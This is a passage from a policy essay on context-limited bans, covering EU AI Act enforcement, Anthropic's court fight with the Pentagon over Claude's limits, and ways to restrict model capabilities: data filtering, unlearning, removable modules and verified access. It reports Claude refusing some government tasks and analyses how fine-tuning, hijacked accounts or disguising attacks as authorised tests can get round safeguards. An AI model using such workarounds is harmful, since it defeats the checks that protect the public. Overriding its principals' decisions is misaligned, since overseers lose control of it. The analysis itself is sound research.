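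Some vendors did react. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the therapy app Ash had become unavailable in Illinois and that its vendor was urging people there to write to their legislators, complaining that the law banned specialised apps but left general chatbots free to do harm. Another app, Earkick, changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Nevada and Utah had also passed laws on AI and mental health that year, so the Illinois law may not have been the only cause.

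Ash's maker had an obvious interest in making the complaint, but the weakness it described is real. A ban that depends on what a product claims to be is easiest to enforce against companies that describe their products openly. If former Ash users took the same problems to a general chatbot, the law would have changed which product they used without getting them a therapist. The law may still have protected people who would have mistaken an app for licensed care.

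### Enforcement so far

Article 5 became enforceable in stages. From February 2025 anyone harmed by a banned practice could go to a national court, but no authority was monitoring compliance. The rules on fines took effect that August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when its AI Office and national authorities began enforcement. The nudification ban began only four months later, so it is too early to judge the bans by the penalties they have produced.

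National governments, which were supposed to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, have been slow. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November 2026 that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the nudification ban. The Commission has started with the companies that distribute the apps. It has put questions to Google, Apple and Meta about their platforms' part in spreading such apps, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

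X blocked Grok from undressing real people months before the ban began, so public outrage and pressure from governments must have caused the change. It shows that a provider can restrict such a function quickly when it wants to.

Delays in member states probably matter less for the ban on nudification than for the ban on emotion recognition. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, and systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Grok probably qualifies on both grounds. National authorities still supervise ordinary employers, so enforcement of the ban on scoring call-centre agents' emotions depends on the governments that are furthest behind.

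Breaches of the emotion ban are also harder to find. A regulator can test an image generator by typing in prompts and looking at the results. But the regulator has to inspect a call centre's settings, or hear from an agent who knows about the scores, to find out whose voices the company is scoring for emotion.

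## AI suppliers' limits on military use

The AI Act does not cover military systems, so the only rule against a particular military use of an AI model may be one the supplier sets. The military customer gets much the same general-purpose model as other customers but agrees by contract not to use it for certain purposes. Such a contract is a private ban limited to one domain. The American order on spyware limits what federal agencies may buy, while a supplier's contract limits what they may do with a product they already have.

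In 2026 such a ban led to a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

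### How a supplier enforces its terms

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic could object or stop supplying Claude, but the Americans whom the surveillance limit protects probably could not sue. The Pentagon can also avoid the limits without a change in the law, by persuading Anthropic to drop them or by buying another company's model.

Anthropic supplements the contract by training Claude to refuse some tasks. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A trained refusal does not depend on anyone discovering a breach, which is an advantage over the bans on tear gas and expanding bullets. But it works only if the model can identify the forbidden use. A request to match two lists of names may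 contain nothing to show whether the lists come from a hospital or a surveillance programme.

Without such refusals, a supplier has to find out what the customer is doing, and armies keep that secret. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether the company "would cause their software to stop working". A supplier may therefore look unreliable just for asking how a customer is using its model.

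### The limit on autonomous weapons

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the position of Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. It describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets by themselves and "take humans out of the loop entirely". It accepts partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine. Claude could therefore presumably pick out targets in drone footage as long as a person decides whether to fire. A person would still be in the loop if an officer approved a hundred of Claude's targets an hour, which would allow 36 seconds for each.

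American law adds little to suppliers' limits. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, explains that Congress has regulated the use of force in general but not autonomous weapons specifically. Those weapons come under the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the government calls it a flexible term.

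Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but suspects that this limit forbids nothing the Pentagon currently wants to do. He writes that the military does not use fully autonomous weapons and that such weapons might not pass legal review. Some ships' missile defences may be exceptions, since Astral Codex Ten gives them as an example of full autonomy that is appropriate today. These systems shoot at missiles instead of people, although Wittes notes that falling debris from intercepted weapons regularly kills people. Anthropic's public statements do not make clear whether Claude could run such a system.

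The limit may also be temporary. Amodei's main objection was that today's models are too unreliable, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. If that is the whole objection, the limit should lapse once the models are good enough. Another reason to keep people involved, given by Astral Codex Ten, is that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters or take part in a coup. Greater reliability would increase this danger, because a weapon would be more likely to carry out an unlawful order. Amodei came close to this point when he said that fully autonomous weapons lack the critical judgement of trained troops, but he also said that they might prove critical to national defence.

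### The limit on mass surveillance

The surveillance limit protects only Americans, so Claude may help analyse intercepted communications from millions of foreigners. It also allows targeted surveillance of an American, such as a court-approved wiretap on a suspected spy.

Between these cases is a large category of surveillance that American law partly allows. According to Astral Codex Ten, intelligence agencies may not set out to gather Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep what they pick up while looking for something else and later search it for a particular person. Officials use "collecting" to mean the search, not the original gathering. A director of national intelligence could therefore deny under oath that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected data on millions of Americans. If a contract forbids "mass surveillance" without defining it,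 officials could relabel what they do in a similar way.

The most important lawful use is probably analysing data that the government buys. A company can sell it records about millions of Americans, and the government may then analyse them as it likes. The main enforceable exception that Astral Codex Ten mentions is for certain phone location data. Until recently, the labour needed to read so much data was a fairly good protection. Suppose a company sold a month of messages from a million people who each sent 40 a day. Reading those 1.2 billion messages at five seconds each would take about 830 people a full working year. A language model could read them all and, in Astral Codex Ten's example, give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

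Whether Anthropic's limit forbids this depends on what counts as surveillance. Amodei had named such analysis as one of his worries, so Anthropic presumably means to forbid it. But as Wittes complains, "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law, and taken literally it covers too much. It includes cameras at the Pentagon's entrance that match visitors' faces against pictures of terrorists, and it might include a study of vaccination records or a map of where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing.

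| Use of Claude | US law | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk analysis of foreigners' communications | Allowed in practice | Allowed |
| Wiretap on one American, with a court's approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bulk analysis of Americans' data bought from companies | Mostly allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Matching faces at the Pentagon's entrance | Allowed | Unclear |
| Proposing targets for an officer to approve | Allowed | Allowed |
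| Choosing and attacking human targets with nobody involved | No specific statute; the Pentagon's directive applies | Forbidden |
| Automatic missile defence | Allowed at least on some ships | Unclear |

Wittes proposes that the limit cover acquiring data but not analysing it, apply only to covert programmes, and extend beyond communications to things like satellite images and DNA databases. He is right that the present wording is too vague for a customer to know what it has agreed to. But covering only acquisition would remove most of the protection against bulk analysis of bought data, because the government can buy data without an AI model. A better definition might also cover analysis, but only when its purpose is to judge or track individuals.

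### How the dispute unfolded

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and objected to the clause containing the two limits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). The main steps in 2026 were these:

- January: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.
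- 24 February: Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".
- 26 February: Amodei publicly refuses.
- 27 February: Hegseth announces that he will exclude Anthropic. Within hours he and OpenAI announce an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models instead.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- 6 March: the Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
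- 9 March: Anthropic sues in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, because each law sends challenges to a different court.
- 8 April: the Washington court refuses to suspend the designation but agrees to hear the case quickly.
- 27 August: Judge Rita Lin in California strikes down one designation.
- 25 September: the Washington court upholds the other by two votes to one.
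- 13 October: Anthropic asks for a rehearing, including by the full court.

According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in an "empty invocation of national security". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude, and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. But the designation that remains in force keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

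Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling is another reason for a rehearing.

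### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The surviving designation relies on a 2018 law meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic had hidden nothing, so the case depended mostly on the word "manipulate".

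Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the term to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. Anthropic controls what Claude will do, so it can deny the Pentagon some of Claude's functions. The majority accepted that Anthropic does so with "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

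Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because an army that wants an up-to-date model has to keep going back to its supplier, whereas a rifle maker that disapproves of a war cannot change the rifles it has already delivered.

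Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. In her view, the law does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

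Henderson's reading seems to fit the list better. On the majority's reading, a firm that openly sells software with some functions locked would also be "manipulating" it to "deny" their use, and Congress is unlikely to have meant to treat that as a security threat. The majority's best argument is that a system that stops working during an operation does the same damage whatever its maker's motives were. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers.

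On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public arguments for AI safety, but found that those arguments had not caused the exclusion. Its reasoning, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had argued for restrictions since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it part of a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article on AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term.

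That timeline is good evidence, but Amodei's speech is hard to separate from his refusal because he refused in a public statement. The next day, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Henderson did not address the question, because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower law, so the two courts mainly conflict over whether the government retaliated.

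Before this dispute, a supplier that insisted on its terms could expect, at worst, to lose the sale. Now it may also lose the business of other companies that use its model in their Pentagon work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

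### The terms OpenAI accepted

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had received guarantees that the Pentagon would not use his company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons either. The terms OpenAI first published were weaker than his statement suggests. Their opening clause allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". Later clauses cited particular laws and policies, including the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

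A contract can refer to the law in two ways. It can promise that the customer will follow the law in force at the time of each use, or it can fix the law as it stood on the day of signing. Anthropic's approach differs from both, because it names a use and forbids it whatever the law says. Suppose the Pentagon replaced its directive with one that no longer required any human judgement for attack drones:

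| Type of clause | Attack drones with nobody involved, after the change | Bulk analysis of bought data today |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the use by name | Still forbidden | Forbidden, if the definition covers analysis |
| Law on the day of signing | The old directive still applies | Mostly allowed |
| Law at the time of use | Allowed, unless another law forbids it | Mostly allowed |

A promise to follow whatever law is in force at the time of use gives the least protection where the customer writes the rules. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without the act of Congress needed to change a statute.

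OpenAI says its contract applies the law as it stood at signing, even if the law later changes. Astral Codex Ten doubts this, because the opening clause refers to "applicable law" without a date and the later clauses do not automatically override it. The expert its writers consulted thought OpenAI's reading highly unusual. They had only the published excerpts, so the full contract might prove them wrong. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract preserves only the restrictions that existed at signing, and those do not prevent bulk analysis of purchased data.

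OpenAI also relied on practical safeguards. It would supply its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, which it said ruled out fully autonomous weapons. That argument is unconvincing because a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. The company also said it would keep full control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around the model. If those safeguards block some lawful uses, OpenAI can deny the Pentagon functions just as Anthropic could, and on the majority's reading its good motives would not matter. If they block only unlawful uses, they add no limit beyond the law.

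### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that officials accountable to voters should decide how the military uses AI. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" of the technology. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, likewise said that military authority does not belong to a tech company, as Fox News reported. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's management. If suppliers could veto military uses, another company might refuse to let its model help with missile defence, and defence policy would depend on which firm had the best model.

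But Anthropic claimed a right to limit only what the Pentagon did with Claude. Wittes argues that a government that dislikes a company's terms can buy something else. The democratic argument is stronger when there are few good suppliers, but in this case OpenAI was available within hours. The argument is also weaker for autonomous weapons than it first appears. The Pentagon writes the detailed rules without a vote in Congress, so "all lawful uses" largely means whatever the Pentagon allows itself to do.

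The Pentagon also says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. If so, Anthropic's limit would have caused the department little trouble beyond the awkwardness of having to ask a supplier about doubtful cases.

A second argument for the government is the need for dependable supply. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

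Claude's refusals of some government tasks are evidence that this is a real problem. An "all lawful uses" clause would not solve it, because the refusals come from how the company trains the model. The Pentagon would do better to test each version before relying on it and to keep a second supplier ready. It had evidently not prepared well for a change of supplier, because some classified work was still running on Claude when the 180-day removal period ended on 2 September.

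In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT introduce a brief arguing that existing law is inadequate when the government applies AI to its huge stores of data. Much of that law dates from a time when nobody could read a million people's messages, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. A use may therefore be lawful only because legislators have not considered it.

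Congress could protect people better by changing the law than a supplier can through a contract. Anthropic's terms bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon replaced it with another supplier. A contract with the military also doesn't cover the rest of the government. Wittes notes that the limits in Anthropic's military contract would not stop immigration agents from using Claude to find migrants. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to refuse to sell to ICE at all, and according to press reports it has no contracts with the agency.

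## Restricting the AI capability itself

A contract that forbids mass surveillance leaves the AI model just as able to carry it out. The alternative is to restrict the ability itself. Developers can do this in four ways, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. not training the model
2. leaving dangerous material out of its training data
3. removing an ability after training
4. keeping the ability but giving it only to verified users

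### Not training the model

Restricting the capability itself comes closest to the mine ban treaty. Nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist, so the argument is mostly about what benefits would be lost. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how large that loss can be. By April 2026, this general-purpose model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. To avoid creating a model skilled at hacking, the company would have had to give up one that was very good at programming.

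Anthropic trained the model but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also expected similar abilities to spread soon. That is a further problem with not training a model, because one developer's restraint has little lasting effect unless its competitors also hold back.

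### Filtering the training data

A language model learns facts from text, so a developer can try to keep it from learning a subject by removing the relevant documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous material, they tested the models with public exam questions on related but fairly harmless topics.

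Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The researchers trained each one from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the filter's first stage, a program searched every document for terms typical of the subject, such as "pathogen", and approved those with few or none, which made up more than 90 percent of the total. In the second stage, a small language model classified the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and deleted every document the word search had flagged, between 8 and 10 percent of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

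The filtered models did worse than an unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions about biological threats. When they had to rate each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They showed no apparent overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge through further training, known as fine-tuning. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. That was the longest attack in the study, so it is unknown how much longer the effect would have lasted. Companies also routinely fine-tune models for innocent reasons. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

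The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a capable attacker. They suspect that good training text would be harder to get than computing power, since the public materials they used cost more than $200,000 to create. A more basic limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody includes it in the request. Suppliers could make use of this by giving trusted users a model connected to a restricted library.

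#### Deleting words instead of documents

A document filter also removes harmless text that appears in the same document as dangerous text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

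Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little knowledge of biology and kept its knowledge of other sciences. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger.

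Filtering can create a different danger, because a model that lacks medical knowledge may give false answers. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria when asked about them. A developer would therefore also have to train such a model to decline medical questions. This was easier than with an unfiltered model. After the same training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

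### Removing an ability afterwards

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model. "Unlearning" trains a finished model a little further to disrupt how it processes the unwanted subject without affecting its other abilities. This takes much less computation, but the results have been fragile. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, one trained without the medical tokens needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to gain medical ability as an unlearned model needed to recover it.

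*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that unlearning often activates dormant parameters that suppress the knowledge but leave it intact, so later training can easily uncover it. The paper proposes a method that prevents this, and reports better resistance to retraining than earlier methods with almost no loss of general ability. Unlearning may therefore improve, but the evidence for filtering is currently stronger.

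A developer can also plan for removal during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that directs knowledge of a chosen subject into designated parameters, which the developer can delete later. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better balance than data filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. It also worked well when documents were mislabeled.

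### Which abilities can be separated

Filtering worked for biological threats because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. It works less well for tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that a model may need to recognise a bad tendency to resist it, but does not need to know a fact to withhold it.

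Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, isolated cybersecurity in a model, but they measured only how well the model predicted the text of research papers on the subject, which is a different skill from finding flaws in programs. If the ability to find flaws comes from general coding ability, as Anthropic reports, removing it would probably make the model a worse programmer. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

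None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to read emotions or to analyse surveillance data, but both look even harder to separate from a model's other abilities. People express anger in novels, emails and product reviews, and a model that could not recognise an angry complaint would be bad at answering it. A developer can choose not to build a dedicated product that scores voices for anger, but a general-purpose model that understands speech might do much the same job.

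Analysing surveillance data mostly consists of reading, matching and summarising records, which hospitals and accountants also need AI to do. Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data doesn't prevent this use, because the user supplies the information in the request. A model can sort a million people's messages by political opinion without having learned anything about those people in training.

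| Ability | Where it comes from | Can developers remove it cleanly? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of biological threats | A small share of specialist documents | Largely, in models of 6.9 billion parameters |
| Medicine, while keeping biology | A larger body of text that overlaps with biology | Largely, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters |
| Finding software flaws | General coding and reasoning | Probably not |
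| Reading emotions in words | Ordinary understanding of language | Probably not; untested |
| Analysing surveillance data | General skill at handling records supplied by the user | Probably not; untested |

The EU's emotion-recognition ban and Anthropic's surveillance limit both concern abilities that developers would struggle to remove. Banning the capability itself would be effective against specialised products, but for general-purpose models it could amount to banning the models.

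### Giving the ability to verified users

A developer that cannot or does not want to remove an ability can still limit who has access to it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why the text of a request is a poor way to judge its danger. A question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise may come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody who wants to make a virus more dangerous. The correct answer is the same for both, so a system that sees only the text must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. Asking users to explain their purpose does not solve this, because they may lie.

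Wybitul's proposal relies on facts about the user that are hard to fake:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk.
2. The supplier chooses a check for each category, such as an identity check for moderate risks or an official biosafety certificate for high ones.
3. Software classifies each answer as the model produces it and looks up the user's credentials.
4. The system gives the answer, refuses it or records it for review.

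An identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of requests. One existing safety filter wrongly refused about 0.5 percent. The cost and the 0.85 percent figure are estimates for a system that Wybitul had not built. The system would link people's names to their questions, and it could shut out honest researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates.

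Proposals for "differential access" in cybersecurity are also meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, control access to riskier ones and limit the most dangerous to a few users. Priority would depend on how securely an organisation can handle the tool and how many others it protects, so a company that secures power grids would get access before a small shop.

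#### What suppliers do now

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them. A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access and gave examples of how the answers differ:

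| Access level | Users | Example of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Refuses to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Writes the demonstration but refuses to try it on a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group under stronger checks | Helps with the live test |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not mean it to be much more capable. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 under different rules, though the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, while Mythos goes only to vetted security teams and life scientists. The safeguards seem to affect ordinary users little. On a set of scientific research tasks,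 Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3.

Verified access is therefore another ban that covers only some domains, depending on who the user is and why they want the capability. The supplier enforces it through software that refuses requests, much as Claude refused some government tasks.

Leakage and relabelling are still possible. An attacker could take over a verified account, so OpenAI requires users with the most permissive access to protect their logins against phishing. A vetted user could also describe a real attack as an authorised test. Checking identity does not rule this out, just as Paragon's vetting of its customers did not stop its spyware from reaching activists' phones. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also monitor use, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at confirming which systems a user is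 targeting and whether the work is authorised.

A government, rather than the supplier, sometimes decides who can use a model. US export controls interrupted access to an earlier model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved.

#### A model with removable parts

A model that refuses a request still has the ability, and a determined user may find a way to use it. Roland and colleagues propose a firmer barrier, which is to add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, virology texts always update the virology module but only sometimes update the shared core. The supplier can then switch the module off for everyone except verified virologists.

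They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth as much training. With a module switched off, it also resisted fine-tuning much better than a model that had gone through unlearning.

Modules also helped when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. With the relevant modules off, the model predicted text on the restricted subjects about as well as an unrestricted model that had completed 60 percent of its training. With ordinary filtering, the figure was 85 percent, because unlabelled documents on those subjects stayed in the training data. The gap widened as the researchers increased the model's size to 5 billion parameters. The 60 percent figure may overstate how much restricted knowledge remained,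 because much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is probably ordinary English. The researchers have not yet tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

A supplier could also delete the modules before releasing a model for anyone to download. Verified access cannot work for a downloaded model, because the supplier no longer controls the computer it runs on.

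### How a weak rule can lower safety

Filtering and access controls are the model developer's job, while a rule about context falls mostly on the firm that applies the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets a standard for one of these firms and not the other. They call the developer the generalist and the firm that adapts the model the specialist. The game runs as follows:

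1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to a safety level *g*.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *s*.
5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to safety, and costs rise with the square of each firm's contribution. If *δ* is the generalist's share, *r* the revenue per unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ the two firms' cost factors, then:

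Generalist's profit = *δrs* − *c*₀*g*²

Specialist's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *g*)²

A legal safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can lower safety if it is below the level the firms would have reached without regulation. This happens when the generalist earns more by investing just enough to keep the specialist in business at that minimum than by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists whenever both firms get a share of the revenue.

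Suppose the firms split revenue equally and *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Each earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

The regulator now requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.40. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist must reach that level alone, at a cost of 0.40², or 0.16. Its half of the revenue is 0.20, so it still makes 0.04 and stays in business. The generalist collects 0.20 without spending anything, more than its earlier profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

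| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A higher minimum for the specialist raises safety but can eliminate its profit. Rules for both firms can leave both better off, because each can then count on the other to invest.

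The example keeps the revenue split fixed, which may make the damage look larger than it is. In a case Laufer and colleagues work through, the firms bargain after learning the rule, and a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist backfired there too.

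The result depends on customers paying for safety. A call centre that buys software to score its agents' emotions does not suffer the harm itself, so it may pay nothing extra for a safer product. In that case the generalist would have little reason to invest in safety even without a weak rule, so the rule could not reduce its investment much. The game also deals with minimum standards, so it fits the EU's duties for high-risk systems better than the EU's flat ban on emotion recognition at work. The nudification ban is less exposed to the problem because it also binds the companies that supply image generators.

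## Whether the precedents predict how AI bans will work

The AI bans are too new to have much of a record, so a forecast of how they will fare has to rely on older bans. The older cases suggest this argument:

1. When a ban left a capability lawful in one domain, people in the forbidden domain could still get it.
2. How much of the forbidden use then continued depended on five features of the ban.
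3. AI systems under rules about context have the same features.
4. The forbidden uses of AI will therefore continue most where those features are strongest.

The five features are these:

- **Same body.** One organisation acts in both domains, as when a farm both treats its pigs and wants them to grow faster.
- **Same product.** The permitted thing is identical to the forbidden one.
- **Stated purpose.** The line depends on what somebody says the thing is for.
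- **Hard to see.** Outsiders cannot easily tell when somebody crosses the line.
- **Pays.** Crossing the line brings money or some other advantage.

Continued use includes both leakage and relabelling.

### Availability is not the same as use

The claim about availability is true, but availability is less useful for predicting violations than it seems. Armies could have bought expanding bullets from the firms that supply police, yet in 2003 Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation of the ban. Violations also don't always require a lawful supply. If Russia made its newer tear gas grenades for the front, it did not need police stocks.

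The choice of cases may also make such bans look worse than they are. Research whaling and tear gas in Ukraine are well documented because they caused disputes, whereas a ban that everybody obeys produces no lawsuits or laboratory reports. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) looked at a much wider set of weapons rules, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. It found that bans on a whole weapon mostly held, while rules that allowed a weapon in only some wartime circumstances failed.

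The limits on submarine warfare are the clearest failure among the precedents. Treaties between the world wars required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before attacking and to provide for the crew's safety. But to do this a submarine had to surface, where it was easy to ram or shoot, so its captain could hardly follow the rule and survive. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

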